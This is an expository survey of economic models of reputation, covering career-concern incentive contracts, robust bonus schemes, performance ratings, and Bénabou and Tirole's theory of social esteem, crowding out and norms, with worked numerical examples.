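Holmström's model rules out pay that depends on current output, but many firms use it. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, sets out the standard theory of such pay for a worker who has no career concerns. She gets a salary plus a share b of her output, and she works until her marginal cost of effort equals b. A larger share makes her work harder but exposes her to more luck, which she dislikes. The best compromise is

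b = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is her aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of luck and c″ is the rate at which her marginal cost rises. With r = 1/2, σ² = 1 and an effort cost of a²/2, her share should be 2/3.

*Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) combines the bonus in a worker's contract with the career incentive she gets from the labour market. A firm should care about the total incentive and use the bonus to make up what the career incentive lacks. A worker close to retirement has little to gain from a better reputation, so her contract should tie pay to performance most strongly.

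In a two-year example, talent and luck each have a variance of 1, r is 1/2 and there is no discounting. The worker has no career incentive in the second year. Employers have seen one year's output, which reduces the variance of her talent to 1/2. Adding the variance of luck, the output that determines her pay has a variance of 3/2, and the formula gives a share of 4/7, or 0.57.

That leaves the firm 3/7 of her second-year output, which it pays for in advance through her salary. The salary depends on the estimate of her talent, and an extra unit of first-year effort raises that estimate by 1/2. Her career incentive is therefore 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, or about 0.21. If her second-year share were one, employers would have no reason to care about her talent, and her career incentive would be zero.

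In the first year, the best total incentive is 5/14, so the bonus share is 1/7, a quarter of the second-year share. For a more cautious worker, with r = 1, the first-year bonus share would be slightly negative, because the career incentive alone would expose her to too much risk.

Career incentives account for only half of the rise in the bonus rate from 1/7 to 4/7. The other half comes from risk, which is greater for a newcomer because employers know less about her talent and she loses pay in both years if she turns out to lack it. The theory therefore predicts that bonuses steepen with age, but only part of the increase replaces career incentives.

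Gibbons and Murphy found support for the prediction in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance. Caruana and Celentani describe the finding as a rise in the pay-performance elasticity as heads of large American companies approach retirement. Their own numerical model produces a similar pattern, partly because firms compensate managers early on for the reputation they lose after a bad year, which weakens the link between pay and performance.

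Top executives' pay rises only slightly with performance. According to Rosen, the elasticity of their pay with respect to stock returns is near 0.1, so a 10% return to shareholders goes with a pay rise of about 1%. Gibbons reports an estimate by Jensen and Murphy that the head of a typical large American firm gets at most $3 for every additional $1,000 of performance. Jensen and Murphy thought this too little to matter, while Haubrich argued that the standard theory can justify it with plausible numbers.

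Executives near retirement differ from younger ones in other ways. They may have gained power over the board and used it to claim more of the profits of a good year. But the data probably understate the change in bonuses, because a rise in pay after a good year may reflect either a bonus or a revised opinion of the executive's talent. These revisions should be larger for newcomers, which makes steeper pay near retirement harder to detect. The result supports the theory reasonably well, but it doesn't establish that boards steepen contracts to replace career incentives.

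### Bonuses that work whatever employers believe

Bonuses make the problem of multiple equilibria more pressing. A firm that wants to save money will cut the bonus until the bonus and the career incentive together are just enough to make people work. A small drop in what the market expects can then make them stop. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* studies the cheapest scheme that leaves no equilibrium in which workers shirk.

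Suppose a worker is equally likely to be able or not. If he shirks, his project succeeds 20% of the time whatever his ability. If he works, it succeeds 80% of the time if he is able and 40% if he is not. He doesn't know his ability, so working raises his chance of success by 40 percentage points. Working costs him 4, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth at least 10 more to him than a failure. The labour market pays 12 more for a worker who is certainly able than for one who certainly isn't, and pay rises linearly with the probability that he is able.

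If the market expects the agent to work, the probability that he is able rises to 2/3 after a success and falls to 1/4 after a failure. The difference is worth 5 to him, so a bonus of 5 is enough. If the market expects him to shirk, the result doesn't change its estimate of his ability, so he needs a bonus of 10. With any bonus between 5 and 10, he works if the market expects him to and shirks if it doesn't.

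The firm could offer every worker a bonus of 10, but it can pay less by offering half of them 10 plus a cent and the other half 7.5, without telling outsiders who gets which. The extra cent ensures that the first half will work whatever anyone believes. Outsiders know this, so they must expect at least half of the workers to be working, which makes a success worth at least 2.5 in future pay. Together with the bonus of 7.5, that is enough to make the second half work too. The average bonus falls to about 8.75. By repeating the argument in finer steps, the firm can spread bonuses between 5 and 10 and reduce the average to about 7.5.

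*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* proves that the cheapest robust scheme uses unequal bonuses when the market's beliefs can undermine effort, and a single bonus otherwise. The result requires only that future pay depend continuously on the market's belief, not that it be linear. In a linear version of the model, the market's beliefs can undermine effort if and only if the workers who gain most from effort are also those the market pays most.

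This arrangement depends on keeping contracts secret. If outsiders could see each worker's contract, workers paid 7.5 could no longer benefit from the assumption that they might be paid 10, and the firm would have to pay everyone 10. The theory therefore offers a reason why firms might pay similar workers differently and keep it quiet. Firms also do both for simpler reasons, such as haggling over pay, and the paper cites only indirect evidence. The theory predicts more unequal pay where better workers end up in better-paying jobs, which fits a study of West Germany by Card, Heining and Kline, but other explanations of inequality would fit it too.

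### What a firm gains by rating its workers

A firm may also control what outsiders learn about performance. It might publish everything, announce a ranking, or combine several results into one score. Outside employers know how the rating scheme works and pay each worker a wage equal to her expected talent given her rating. Because the wage is linear in expected talent, its average is the same under every scheme, so the firm can choose a scheme only for its effect on effort.

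With one worker and well-behaved distributions, the firm should disclose her output in full. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, from October 2026, shows that this changes when workers have related talents, perhaps because the firm hired them by the same standards. A colleague's good result then raises outsiders' estimate of a worker's talent, since it suggests a strong cohort, but lowers their estimate of her effort, because a strong cohort explains part of her success. Outsiders who see both results rely less on hers, so she has less reason to work.

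Suppose first that ratings are confidential, so each worker's prospective employers see only her own rating. The firm would ideally have wages follow the score for effort, but outsiders will pay only for talent. With normal distributions, the best rating gives equal weight to the estimate of talent that outsiders would make if they saw all the results and the score for effort, scaled to have the same variance as that estimate.

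The table applies this to two workers whose talents have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and whose luck is independent. Effort a costs a²/2, so the first three columns of results are effort levels.

| Variance of luck | Both outputs disclosed | Own output only | Best confidential rating | Weight on colleague's output, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.22 |
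| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.27 |

When luck has a large effect on output, a worker's rating should rise with her colleague's success. Her own output then reveals little about her talent, and including the colleague's result makes the rating more informative about it, so outsiders respond to the rating more. If luck has only a small effect, the rating should fall with the colleague's success, as it does in a ranking. Comparing workers becomes more attractive when some luck affects them both, such as a good year for the whole industry, because the comparison removes the effect of that shared luck.

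If the two talents were unrelated, effort in the last row would be 0.80 under all three schemes. Similar colleagues therefore weaken incentives when the firm publishes all its results, which gives it a reason to hire people with diverse skills. They strengthen incentives when the firm uses well-designed confidential ratings, which gives it a reason to hire people who resemble each other.

For distributions that aren't normal, the paper gives upper and lower limits on the effort that the best rating can produce. In its worked example, the limits are never more than 3.6% apart, and a rating built in the same way raises effort by at least 25% compared with full disclosure.

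Ratings are less useful to the firm when everyone can see them, because publishing each worker's own output then reveals everyone's output. When workers have the same cost of effort, the firm can do no better than full disclosure, and effort in the last row falls from 0.86 to 0.66.

Hiding some information can still raise total effort when workers' effort costs differ. In the paper's example, one of three workers responds nine times as strongly to any incentive as each of the other two. With a talent correlation of 0.6 and unit variances, full disclosure leads to efforts of 0.42, 0.42 and 3.78. The best public rating changes them to 0.15, 0.15 and 4.49. It largely keeps the other two workers' results from affecting the third worker's reputation, which raises total effort from 4.62 to 4.79 even though the other two work less.

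*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* concludes that firms prefer confidential ratings and workers prefer public ones, since under public ratings workers earn the same on average and work less. It relates this to pay secrecy, noting that about 60% of American private-sector workers say their employer bans or discourages talk about pay. The workers' preference depends on the assumption that their first wage is fixed. If employers paid in advance for the effort they expect, as in Holmström's model, workers would share the firm's preference in every row of the table, because their effort is below the efficient level of 1 and the extra output is worth more than the effort needed to produce it.

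The evidence on ratings is mostly anecdotal. Microsoft, Adobe and General Electric gave up strict rankings, while Google, Meta and Amazon have recently made theirs tougher, but these firms also had to consider teamwork, staff retention and labour costs. A study of Colombian graduates by MacLeod and colleagues, which the paper cites, is more direct evidence of how employers learn. Employers there paid more to graduates of colleges with a good reputation. When a new exit exam gave employers a measure of each graduate's skill, pay came to depend less on the college's reputation and more on individual scores. This is what we would expect if employers use a group's results to make up for poor information about its members, but it doesn't show whether the students worked any harder.

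## Bénabou and Tirole's model: reputation as social esteem

In Bénabou and Tirole's model of good deeds, observers see what a person did but not why, much as employers in the career models see what a manager produces but not how hard she worked. A person may have given blood because she is generous, because she was paid, or because her neighbours were watching. Her choice depends on the sum of the three motives, and observers must guess how much each one contributed.

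### Two tastes and two reputations

People in the model differ in two ways. Their taste for the good deed, va, is the value they place on contributing one more unit. Their taste for money, vy, is the value they place on one more unit of reward. Each person knows her own tastes, while observers know only how tastes vary across the population. She contributes an amount a, such as hours of volunteering, at a cost of C(a), and a sponsor such as a charity pays her y per unit. (If y is negative, she pays to take part.) Reputation aside, her payoff is

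(va + vy·y)a − C(a).

Her reputation adds

x[γaE(va | a, y) − γyE(vy | a, y)].

E(va | a, y) is the posterior mean of her generosity, given her contribution and the reward on offer, and E(vy | a, y) is the same for her greed. She gains γa from each unit of expected generosity and loses γy from each unit of expected greed. The factor x measures visibility, which might mean the chance that others notice the deed, the number of people who hear about it or how long they remember it. Two weights, μa = xγa and μy = xγy, replace the single μ used so far.

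In the self-image interpretation, x reflects the chance that a person will later forget her motives. If she cares how she will judge herself, she has a reason to avoid situations that would test her. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which people could choose not to find out how their decisions affected others. Many apparent altruists chose not to know and then acted selfishly.

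Holmström derives the linear form from a market, but Bénabou and Tirole assume it and defend the assumption in a footnote. Their weights γa and γy are therefore free parameters that could be large, small or zero.

### How a reward spoils a good deed

Suppose the two tastes follow independent normal distributions, everyone has the same image concerns, and nobody minds looking greedy (γy = 0). Let a contribution of a cost a²/2, which is the paper's cost function ka²/2 with k = 1. One more unit then costs her a and brings her va + vy·y, plus whatever it adds to her reputation payoff. If r is that addition, she chooses

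a = va + vy·y + r.

Observers know y and can work out r, so her contribution tells them the sum va + vy·y. They can't tell how much of the sum is generosity and how much is love of money. If the sum is higher than average, their best guess is that generosity accounts for a share of the excess equal to its share of the variance:

ρ = σa²/(σa² + y²σy²) = 1/(1 + y²θ²).

Here θ is σy/σa, the spread of tastes for money divided by the spread of tastes for the deed. (In the career models, the same letter stood for talent.) The number ρ does the same job as the weight k on output in the two-year career model. One more unit of contribution raises observers' estimate of her generosity by ρ, so r is μaρ, and the average contribution is

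v̄a + v̄y·y + μa/(1 + y²θ²),

where v̄a and v̄y are the average tastes. A reward increases the second term and reduces the third.

In one of the paper's examples, the average tastes are 4 for the deed and 3 for money, θ is 0.2 and μa is 44:

| Reward y | Weight on generosity, ρ | Contribution due to tastes and reward | Contribution due to reputation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
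| 1 | 0.96 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 49 | 4.4 | 53.4 |

Contributions rise slightly until the reward reaches about 0.9, then fall until the reward reaches 6.7. Any reward between about 2 and 12.7 produces lower contributions than no reward, which economists call crowding out. Psychologists call the underlying idea the overjustification effect, in which a reward makes people doubt that someone acted out of conviction.

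The example relies on very strong image concerns, which account for 44 of the 48 units people contribute without a reward. With these tastes, contributions fall over some range of rewards only if μa is above about 23, and a reward can bring contributions below their level without a reward only if μa is above 30. The thresholds are much lower when observers are less sure how much people care about money. If tastes for money varied as much as tastes for the deed (θ = 1), the thresholds would be about 4.6 and 6.

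If observers knew everyone's taste for money, they could subtract its effect exactly. Then ρ would stay at one, and a reward would always increase contributions. Crowding out therefore requires uncertainty about both tastes. It is stronger if generous people also tend to like money. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tastes, even the smallest reward would lower the average contribution in this example.

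A reward also changes who contributes. At y = 5, everyone loses 22 units of reputational motive and gains five times her own taste for money. People whose taste for money is above 4.4 therefore contribute more than without a reward, and everyone else contributes less. Bénabou and Tirole say this fits a 1973 study by William Upton, who found that payment brought in new blood donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free.

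Bénabou and Tirole also use the formula to explain why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas. These gifts are cheap compared with the donation, and people differ little in how much they want one, so the gift hardly changes what observers infer about the donor's motives.

### Small rewards and the appearance of greed

If people also mind looking greedy, the average contribution has one more term, −μy·yθ²/(1 + y²θ²). When observers are much less sure how greedy people are than how much they like the particular task, this term makes small rewards sharply reduce contributions.

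In a second example from the paper, the average tastes are 3 for the deed and 1 for money, both image weights are 1, and θ is 5. The average contribution is 4 with no reward and falls to 1.2 with a reward of 0.2. A reward raises the average contribution above 4 only if it exceeds 1.6. A charge of 0.2 would raise the average contribution to 5.8.

The reason is that the meaning of a large contribution reverses at zero. People who contribute a lot appear not to care much about money when contributing costs them money, but appear to care about it more than most when contributing pays. Bénabou and Tirole consider this reversal robust, but warn that the extreme size of the effect near zero comes from their choice of normal distributions and quadratic costs.

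Outside the laboratory, the reversal need not happen at a fee of zero. A volunteer who could earn 20 an hour elsewhere still loses money if a charity pays her 5, so accepting the fee doesn't make her look greedy. She starts to risk looking greedy when the fee gets close to 20. This effect usually doesn't show up in experiments, because once people are in the laboratory they have nothing more profitable to do with their time.

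A charity might try to avoid the problem by letting people refuse the reward. In one blood-donation experiment, women's willingness to donate fell when the organisers offered a fee and recovered when donors could pass it on to charity. But refusing a reward can also look suspicious. Suppose some people don't care about their image and others care only about that. The first group would never turn down money, so anyone who refuses must belong to the second. Observers learn nothing about her generosity, so her reputation is only average. If people who take part and accept the fee have a better reputation than that, she will accept it too, and nobody will refuse.

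### Why publicity has limits

A sponsor can also try to encourage good deeds by making them more visible, for instance with plaques, medals or published lists of donors. If everyone had the same image concerns, observers could allow for them exactly. With no reward, doubling the visibility x would then double the part of the average contribution that comes from reputation.

In reality, some people care about their image more than others, and observers can't easily tell who they are. Suppose there is no reward and nobody minds looking greedy. Let the taste for the deed and the image concern γa both have a variance of 1. A person contributes

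a = va + xγaρ.

Observers can no longer separate generosity from a desire for praise. The share of a surprisingly large contribution that they attribute to generosity is

ρ = 1/(1 + x²ρ²).

The number ρ appears on both sides because the people who most want praise contribute less when observers discount what they do, which in turn makes contributions a better guide to generosity. When x is large, ρ is roughly x to the power −2/3. The reputational part of the average contribution is xρ times the average image concern, so it grows only as the cube root of x. If the average image concern is 3, the results are:

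| Visibility x | Weight on generosity, ρ | Reputational part of contribution | The same if everyone's image concern were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 11.8 | 192 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 23.9 | 1,536 |

At high levels of visibility, doubling the effect takes an eightfold increase in visibility. More publicity always increases contributions in this example, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so a sponsor who has to pay for publicity should eventually stop adding more. Bénabou and Tirole describe anonymous gifts as very rare and widely considered the most admirable. The argument also fits this attitude, because a donor who stays anonymous is unlikely to be giving for the praise.

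Bénabou and Tirole derive the cube root for cases in which everyone is equally averse to looking greedy. They consider only equilibria in which reputation is linear in the contribution, and they can't rule out equilibria in which it is not. If a deed is well paid and people mainly fear looking greedy, more publicity can reduce contributions.

### Honour and stigma

Many good deeds, such as voting or giving blood, are yes-or-no choices. For these, Bénabou and Tirole simplify the model by assuming that everyone has the same known taste for money, so observers want to learn only a person's taste for the deed, now written v. The net cost of taking part is c − y, and the image weight is μ.

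Anyone with v above some cutoff v* takes part. Observers know the cutoff, so they estimate a participant's generosity at the average of v above it and an abstainer's at the average below it. Honour is the amount by which the participants' average exceeds the average for the whole population, and stigma is the amount by which the abstainers' average falls short of it. Taking part earns the honour and avoids the stigma, so it is worth μ times the sum of the two. The person at the cutoff is indifferent:

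v* + μ(honour + stigma) = c − y.

Suppose v is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the net cost is 0.8 and μ is 0.6. If nobody cared about reputation, only the 20% of people with v above 0.8 would take part. Average generosity would be 0.9 among participants, 0.4 among abstainers and 0.5 overall, so honour would be 0.4 and stigma 0.1. With a uniform distribution, honour and stigma add up to 0.5 at any cutoff, so the reputational gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This lowers the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises participation to 50%, with honour and stigma both at 0.25.

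The number of people who take part normally affects the reputational gain. As participation spreads, less generous people join, so honour falls. The people who still abstain are also less generous, so stigma rises. If stigma rises by more than honour falls, each new participant makes it harder for others to abstain.

This happens when the density of v is 2v on the same interval, so that ungenerous people are rare. The sum of honour and stigma is then

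(2/3)/(1 + v*).

It is 1/3 when almost nobody takes part and 2/3 when almost everybody does, so the social pressure doubles.

### Several stable norms

If people care enough about their image, this pressure can support more than one norm. Suppose the density is still 2v, μ is 9 and the net cost is 5. If everyone takes part, observers assume that anyone who abstains has v = 0. The average of v is 2/3, so abstaining lowers a person's reputational payoff by 9 × 2/3 = 6. This is more than the net cost of 5, so even someone with no taste for the deed takes part.

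If nobody takes part, observers assume that anyone who does has v = 1. This raises her reputation payoff by 9 × 1/3 = 3. Even the most generous person gains only 1 + 3 = 4 from taking part, which is less than 5, so nobody does.

There is also an equilibrium in which about 93% of people take part, but it is unstable. If slightly more take part, the pressure on the rest grows until everyone does, and if slightly fewer do, participation falls to zero. Two communities with identical values and costs could therefore behave in opposite ways, each with correct expectations, even though nobody in the model wants to conform for its own sake.

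A moderate image weight gives a different pair of norms. With μ = 3 and a net cost of 1.9, the stable outcomes are full participation and participation of about 41%. For weights between 3/2 and 6, Bénabou and Tirole's formula for the marginal person's total return, v* + (2μ/3)/(1 + v*), is U-shaped in v*, so the stable outcome with some abstainers is the one with lower participation. They mistakenly describe the return as hump-shaped and say that this outcome has the higher participation. Their main point, that several norms can be stable, still holds.

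Small changes in incentives can have large effects in such a case. Full participation is the only equilibrium at a net cost of 1.8, but nobody takes part at 2.05.

These image weights are high. With μ = 9, seeming one unit more generous adds nine times as much to a person's payoff as being one unit more generous adds to their payoff from doing the deed. Bénabou and Tirole show that if μ is at most one and the density is log-concave, as it is for normal, uniform and many other common distributions, there is only one equilibrium and a higher reward always increases participation.

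### How the distribution of generosity matters

How social pressure changes with participation depends on the shape of the density, a general result they credit to Ian Jewitt. If the density rises throughout, as in the example, the sum of honour and stigma grows as more people take part. If it falls throughout, the sum shrinks. If it has a single peak, the sum falls and then rises as the cutoff moves up, so pressure tends to be strong when nearly everyone or hardly anyone takes part and weaker in between.

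The model helps explain why people treat crime and heroism differently. Most people would never commit a serious crime, so a clean record earns little honour, but a conviction carries a heavy stigma. Few people would donate a kidney to a stranger, so donors earn great honour and people who don't donate face almost no stigma.

The distribution of v also affects how well rewards and penalties work. Suppose μ is 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. With the density 2v, lowering the net cost by 0.01 lowers the cutoff by about 0.014, because greater participation adds to the pressure to participate. With the density 2(1 − v), where very generous people are rare, it lowers the cutoff by less than 0.008, because greater participation reduces the honour of participating.

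The 2005 working-paper version of Bénabou and Tirole finds a similar difference in the fees that sponsors want to announce. When honour is the main motive, a charity would like to commit publicly to paying donors a low fee. This announcement isn't credible, because observers expect the charity and the donors to secretly agree on a higher fee afterwards, which would benefit both. When stigma is the main motive, the charity would rather announce a high fee, because the extra participation puts pressure on everyone else. It might later want to cut the fee in secret, but donors wouldn't agree.

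Excuses can also reduce participation. In the uniform example, suppose half the population can't take part, for reasons that observers can't check. Stigma falls because an abstainer may have a good excuse, and only about 42% of those able to take part do so, instead of 50%. If instead half the population has to take part, and observers don't know which half, honour falls and only about 36% of those with a choice take part.

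When some people have an excuse for not taking part, social pressure weakens as participation rises, which makes multiple stable norms less likely. Pressure instead grows with participation when some people have no choice but to take part, so multiple norms become more likely.

In *A theory of esteem based peer pressure*, Adriani and Sonderegger prove some of Jewitt's results for which no proof had been publicly available. They also show that when the density is U-shaped, so that extreme types are the most common, social pressure is strongest when the group is evenly split, which is the reverse of the pattern for a single-peaked density.

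Bénabou and Tirole find more generally that people have more reason to signal when the distribution of v has fatter tails. If v is uniform from 0 to 1 and the less generous half leaves the group, the sum of honour and stigma falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The remaining members are more generous on average, but they have less reason to signal because they can no longer be mistaken for someone very ungenerous.

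### Laws and norms

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, use the same linear payoff to study what governments should do. The image term is now

μ(E[v | a, y] − v̄).

Subtracting the population average v̄ makes the term directly measure the honour of taking part or the stigma of abstaining, without changing anyone's choice. They also drop the uncertainty about greed, so the strong form of crowding out, in which a reward reduces participation, can't occur. And they keep μ low enough to rule out multiple equilibria.

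With a single-peaked density, Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Only the worst people fail to perform respectable acts, such as not stealing, and only the best people perform admirable acts. Many people perform modal acts and many don't, so observers learn little either way. Social pressure is weakest for modal acts, and these need the largest subsidies. Buying an electric car might change from an admirable act to a modal one and then to a respectable one as the price falls, in which case the best subsidy would first rise and later fall.

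The main new question is what citizens can learn from a law. A government may know more than its citizens about how honest most people are or how much harm an activity causes, and citizens can try to infer this from the penalties it sets. If penalties cost nothing to impose, the government can choose the level that produces the behaviour it wants. If they are costly, it also wants to encourage good behaviour by influencing citizens' beliefs.

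Whether the government sets a milder or harsher penalty than it would if citizens already knew the facts depends on what it knows. Suppose it knows that nearly everyone pays their taxes. Citizens would take a harsh penalty as a sign that evasion is common, which would reduce its stigma. The government therefore sets a milder penalty and accepts somewhat lower compliance. Citizens believe that evasion is rare because a government facing widespread evasion would lose too much by setting the same mild penalty. If the government instead knows that pollution does more damage than people think, it sets a harsher penalty to show how serious the harm is. In both cases, citizens correctly infer what the government knows from the penalty.

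Every government would like people to believe that their neighbours are watching closely, and would gain just as much from this belief if it were false, so Bénabou and Tirole conclude that people can learn nothing from its choice of penalty. Nor can people fully learn society's values from the penalty when the act is admirable, because the act brings less honour once people hear that many others are generous.

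They point to several empirical studies that build on the model. Besley, Jensen and Persson studied local tax evasion in Britain from 1980 to 2009, including the years of an unpopular poll tax, 1990 to 1993. Evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% and was still above its original level in 2009, long after the old kind of tax had returned. A dynamic version of the model predicts this slow recovery, because evasion carries less stigma once more people evade. But people might also have kept evading because they had learned how easy it was, even if they didn't care about their reputations.

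Jia and Persson tested a more specific prediction about couples in China with a Han father and an ethnic minority mother. By custom, most such couples registered their children under the father's ethnicity. When the government introduced benefits for minority children, more couples chose the mother's, and the increase was larger in places where the custom had been stronger. The model predicts this if stigma maintains the custom, since each couple that breaks it makes it easier for others to do the same. However, places with a stronger custom also had more couples left to switch, which could account for some of the difference.

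## What exactly is linear, and when the assumption costs nothing

The career models and the models of good deeds share the payoff μE[θ|s], which is linear in both the posterior mean and the posterior distribution. Linearity in the distribution means that if observers' belief is an equal mixture of two other beliefs, the payoff is halfway between the payoffs from those two. This property is weaker than linearity in the mean, because some curved payoffs have it too. Bénabou and Tirole argue in a footnote that assuming it loses little generality. They are largely right about one kind of curved payoff, but their argument doesn't extend to another kind that is easy to confuse with it.

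### Three payoffs

Ignore the weight μ for now, and let φ and V be curved functions such as the square root. The payoffs to tell apart are:

- A, the posterior mean, E[θ|s];
- B, the posterior expectation of a curved function of the type, E[φ(θ)|s];
- C, a curved function of the posterior mean, V(E[θ|s]).

B applies the curve to each possible type and then averages the results, while C averages the types first and then applies the curve. The table uses the square root for both curves, and its last column averages over the two things observers might find out.

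| Payoff | Type is surely 4 | Type is 0 or 8, observers unsure | Type is 0 or 8, observers find out which |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

Observers who are sure that the type is 4 have the same posterior mean as observers who think 0 and 8 are equally likely. An agent with payoff B prefers to face the first group, because her payoff is √4 = 2 with them and only ½√8 ≈ 1.41 with the second. An agent with payoff C is indifferent between the two groups.

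The reverse is true before the evidence arrives. Suppose the agent's type is 0 or 8 with equal chance, she doesn't know which, and she can choose whether observers will find out. With B, she expects 1.41 whatever she chooses, because her payoff averaged over everything observers might learn equals the prior average of φ(θ). With C, she gets 2 if they learn nothing, 1.90 on average if they see a test that is right 80% of the time, and 1.41 on average if they learn everything, so she prefers that they learn nothing. If V curved upwards instead, she would want them to learn as much as possible.

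This comparison applies to an agent who doesn't know her type, or to the average over a whole population. Under all three payoffs, an agent who knows her type is 8 wants observers to learn it.

Holmström's career model can produce any of the three payoffs. The standard version gives payoff A. Payoff B arises if output is a curved function of talent. Payoff C arises if the manager is risk-averse, because her wage equals her expected talent and her utility is a curved function of that wage. Vaeth (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Public Recognition Schemes*, gives the case of the risk-averse manager as one reason why people might be risk-averse about their image. He allows the payoff to be any function of observers' belief, and notes that virtually all earlier work on such schemes sets it equal to the posterior mean.

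Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, use B for experts who want to seem well informed. They note that this form follows from a two-period model if information about the expert's ability has no value in the second period. Holmström's example of managers and jobs shows why the condition matters. A manager with expected talent m earns 10 + m in a routine job and 3m in a demanding one, and employers give her whichever job suits their estimate. If her talent is 0 or 10 with equal chance, she earns 15 while employers are unsure. If they learn her talent before assigning the job, she earns 10 or 30, which averages 20, because they can put her in the right job. The information is useful to employers, so her payoff is not linear in their belief.

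### Renaming the type

Bénabou and Tirole's footnote considers a payoff of form B, E[φ(v)|a, y], where v is generosity, a is the contribution and y is the reward. They say that using it would be essentially equivalent to changing the density of v. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A person whom observers know to have generosity v gets esteem φ(v). If they are unsure, she gets the average of φ(v) under their belief.
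2. Esteem always rises with generosity. One can therefore describe each person by w = φ(v) instead of v, and everyone keeps the same place in the order.
3. Bayes' rule works the same way whatever the labels. If φ is the square root, observers who put a probability of 0.3 on v = 0.25 put the same probability on w = 0.5.
4. The posterior mean of w is therefore the same number as E[φ(v)|a, y], so the payoff is linear in the expected value of the new type.
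5. The theory allows many different densities of the type, so it already covers the renamed model.

The covariance formula of Dewatripont and colleagues carries over to payoff B in the same way, with talent θ replaced by φ(θ). The career incentive is then the covariance of φ(θ) with the score.

The claim that the theory already covers the renamed model is weak, partly because renaming changes the shape of the prior, even though it changes nobody's generosity. If v is uniform between 0 and 1 and φ is the square root, then w has the density 2w, so low values become rare. With this density, social pressure in the yes-or-no model grows as more people take part. A modeller who assumes a uniform density and a linear payoff would miss this effect.

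If v is normal, w is normal only if φ is a straight line. Suppose esteem is e^v in the model with rewards, and observers attribute half of any surprise in a person's motivation to generosity. An extra unit of inferred motivation then multiplies her expected esteem by e^0.5, or about 1.65, rather than adding a fixed amount as it does when esteem is linear. The reputational motive now differs between people, and the simple formula for the average contribution fails. Bénabou and Tirole say that their normal specification is best read as a local approximation, consistent with their linear preferences. That seems right, since any smooth φ is nearly straight over a narrow enough range of types.

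Apart from cost and reputation, a person with generosity v gets a direct payoff of v from doing the deed. In terms of the new type w, that payoff is w², so making the reputation payoff linear makes the direct payoff quadratic.

This can overturn a result. Bénabou and Tirole prove that the yes-or-no model has only one equilibrium if the image weight is at most one and the density is log-concave. The renamed model meets both conditions, with a weight of one and a density of 2w, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes a direct payoff of w, not w². At a net cost of 0.62, the renamed model has two stable outcomes. In one, 87% of people take part. In the other, everyone does, because an abstainer would lose esteem worth 0.67.

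This happens because the square root is very steep near zero. For someone with v = 0.01, seeming slightly more generous is worth five times as much per unit as the weight of one implies. Renaming the type is algebraically exact, but one has to check each theorem again before applying it to the new type.

### Why renaming doesn't work for payoff C

Relabeling the type θ as ψ(θ) makes C linear if V(E[θ|s]) equals the posterior mean of ψ(θ) for every belief. This is possible only if V is a straight line. When observers are certain of θ, the two are equal only if ψ(θ) = V(θ), so no other label can work. If V is the square root and observers think types 0 and 8 are equally likely, the posterior mean of V(θ) is the average of 0 and 2.83, or 1.41, whereas C is √4 = 2.

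Applying a nonlinear function to the agent's expected type gives the same payoff as averaging that function over observers' beliefs if her action reveals her type exactly, because observers are then certain of it. This happens in Bénabou and Tirole's continuous model when there is no reward and everyone has the same image concerns. With a reward, contributions no longer reveal generosity exactly, so the two calculations are no longer equivalent.

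Renaming also fails for schemes that sort people into broad groups. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, by Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, uses a version of C in which the curve applies to the gap between the posterior mean and a reference point. Renaming works for this payoff too if everyone's exact performance reveals their type. But if observers learn only which tier a person reached, everyone in the tier gets the esteem due to its average member. That generally differs from the average esteem its members would get if observers knew each member's type.

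Even full revelation isn't enough to answer questions about privacy. To compare publishing everyone's contributions with publishing none, we also need the payoff when observers know nothing, which differs between B and C.

It may be hard to tell B from C by watching who takes part. Suppose v is uniform between 0 and 1, half the population does a good deed, and the curve is the square root. The reputational gain from taking part is then 0.39 under B and 0.37 under C. But publishing a list of participants would leave the population's average reputational payoff unchanged under B and lower it under C.

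### Only two types

When there are only two types, a belief is a single number, the probability p of the higher type. If the types are 0 and 8 and the curve is again the square root, A is 8p, B is 2.83p and C is √(8p). A and B are both linear in p, so they differ only in how much each percentage point of reputation is worth. In B, the weight μ can absorb any increasing φ, because no one has a type between the two and the shape of φ there doesn't matter. If φ(0) isn't zero, it adds a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

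Assuming a linear payoff therefore loses no generality in a two-type model, as long as the true payoff has form B. Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplest example has two levels of ability, and the expert maximises the probability that observers assign to the higher one. The conditions under which she reports honestly don't involve the function v(t).

Payoff C stays curved even here. In the earlier two-type manager example, taking the square root of the posterior mean lowered the career incentive from 0.6 to about 0.45, while Payoff B would leave it at 0.6. The adviser's payoff of 2p − p², from *Reputation without a Control Group*, is also curved in p, so renaming her two types could not make it linear.

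### Esteem for rank

People may care more about how they seem to compare with others than about how generous they seem. *The Theory of the Open Shop Trade Union Reconsidered* (Corneo 1995) applies this kind of status-seeking to union membership. In its signalling game, the reputation a worker gains by joining depends on how many colleagues belong. In a footnote on the 1997 version of this work, Bénabou and Tirole show that esteem for rank fits their model once one renames the type.

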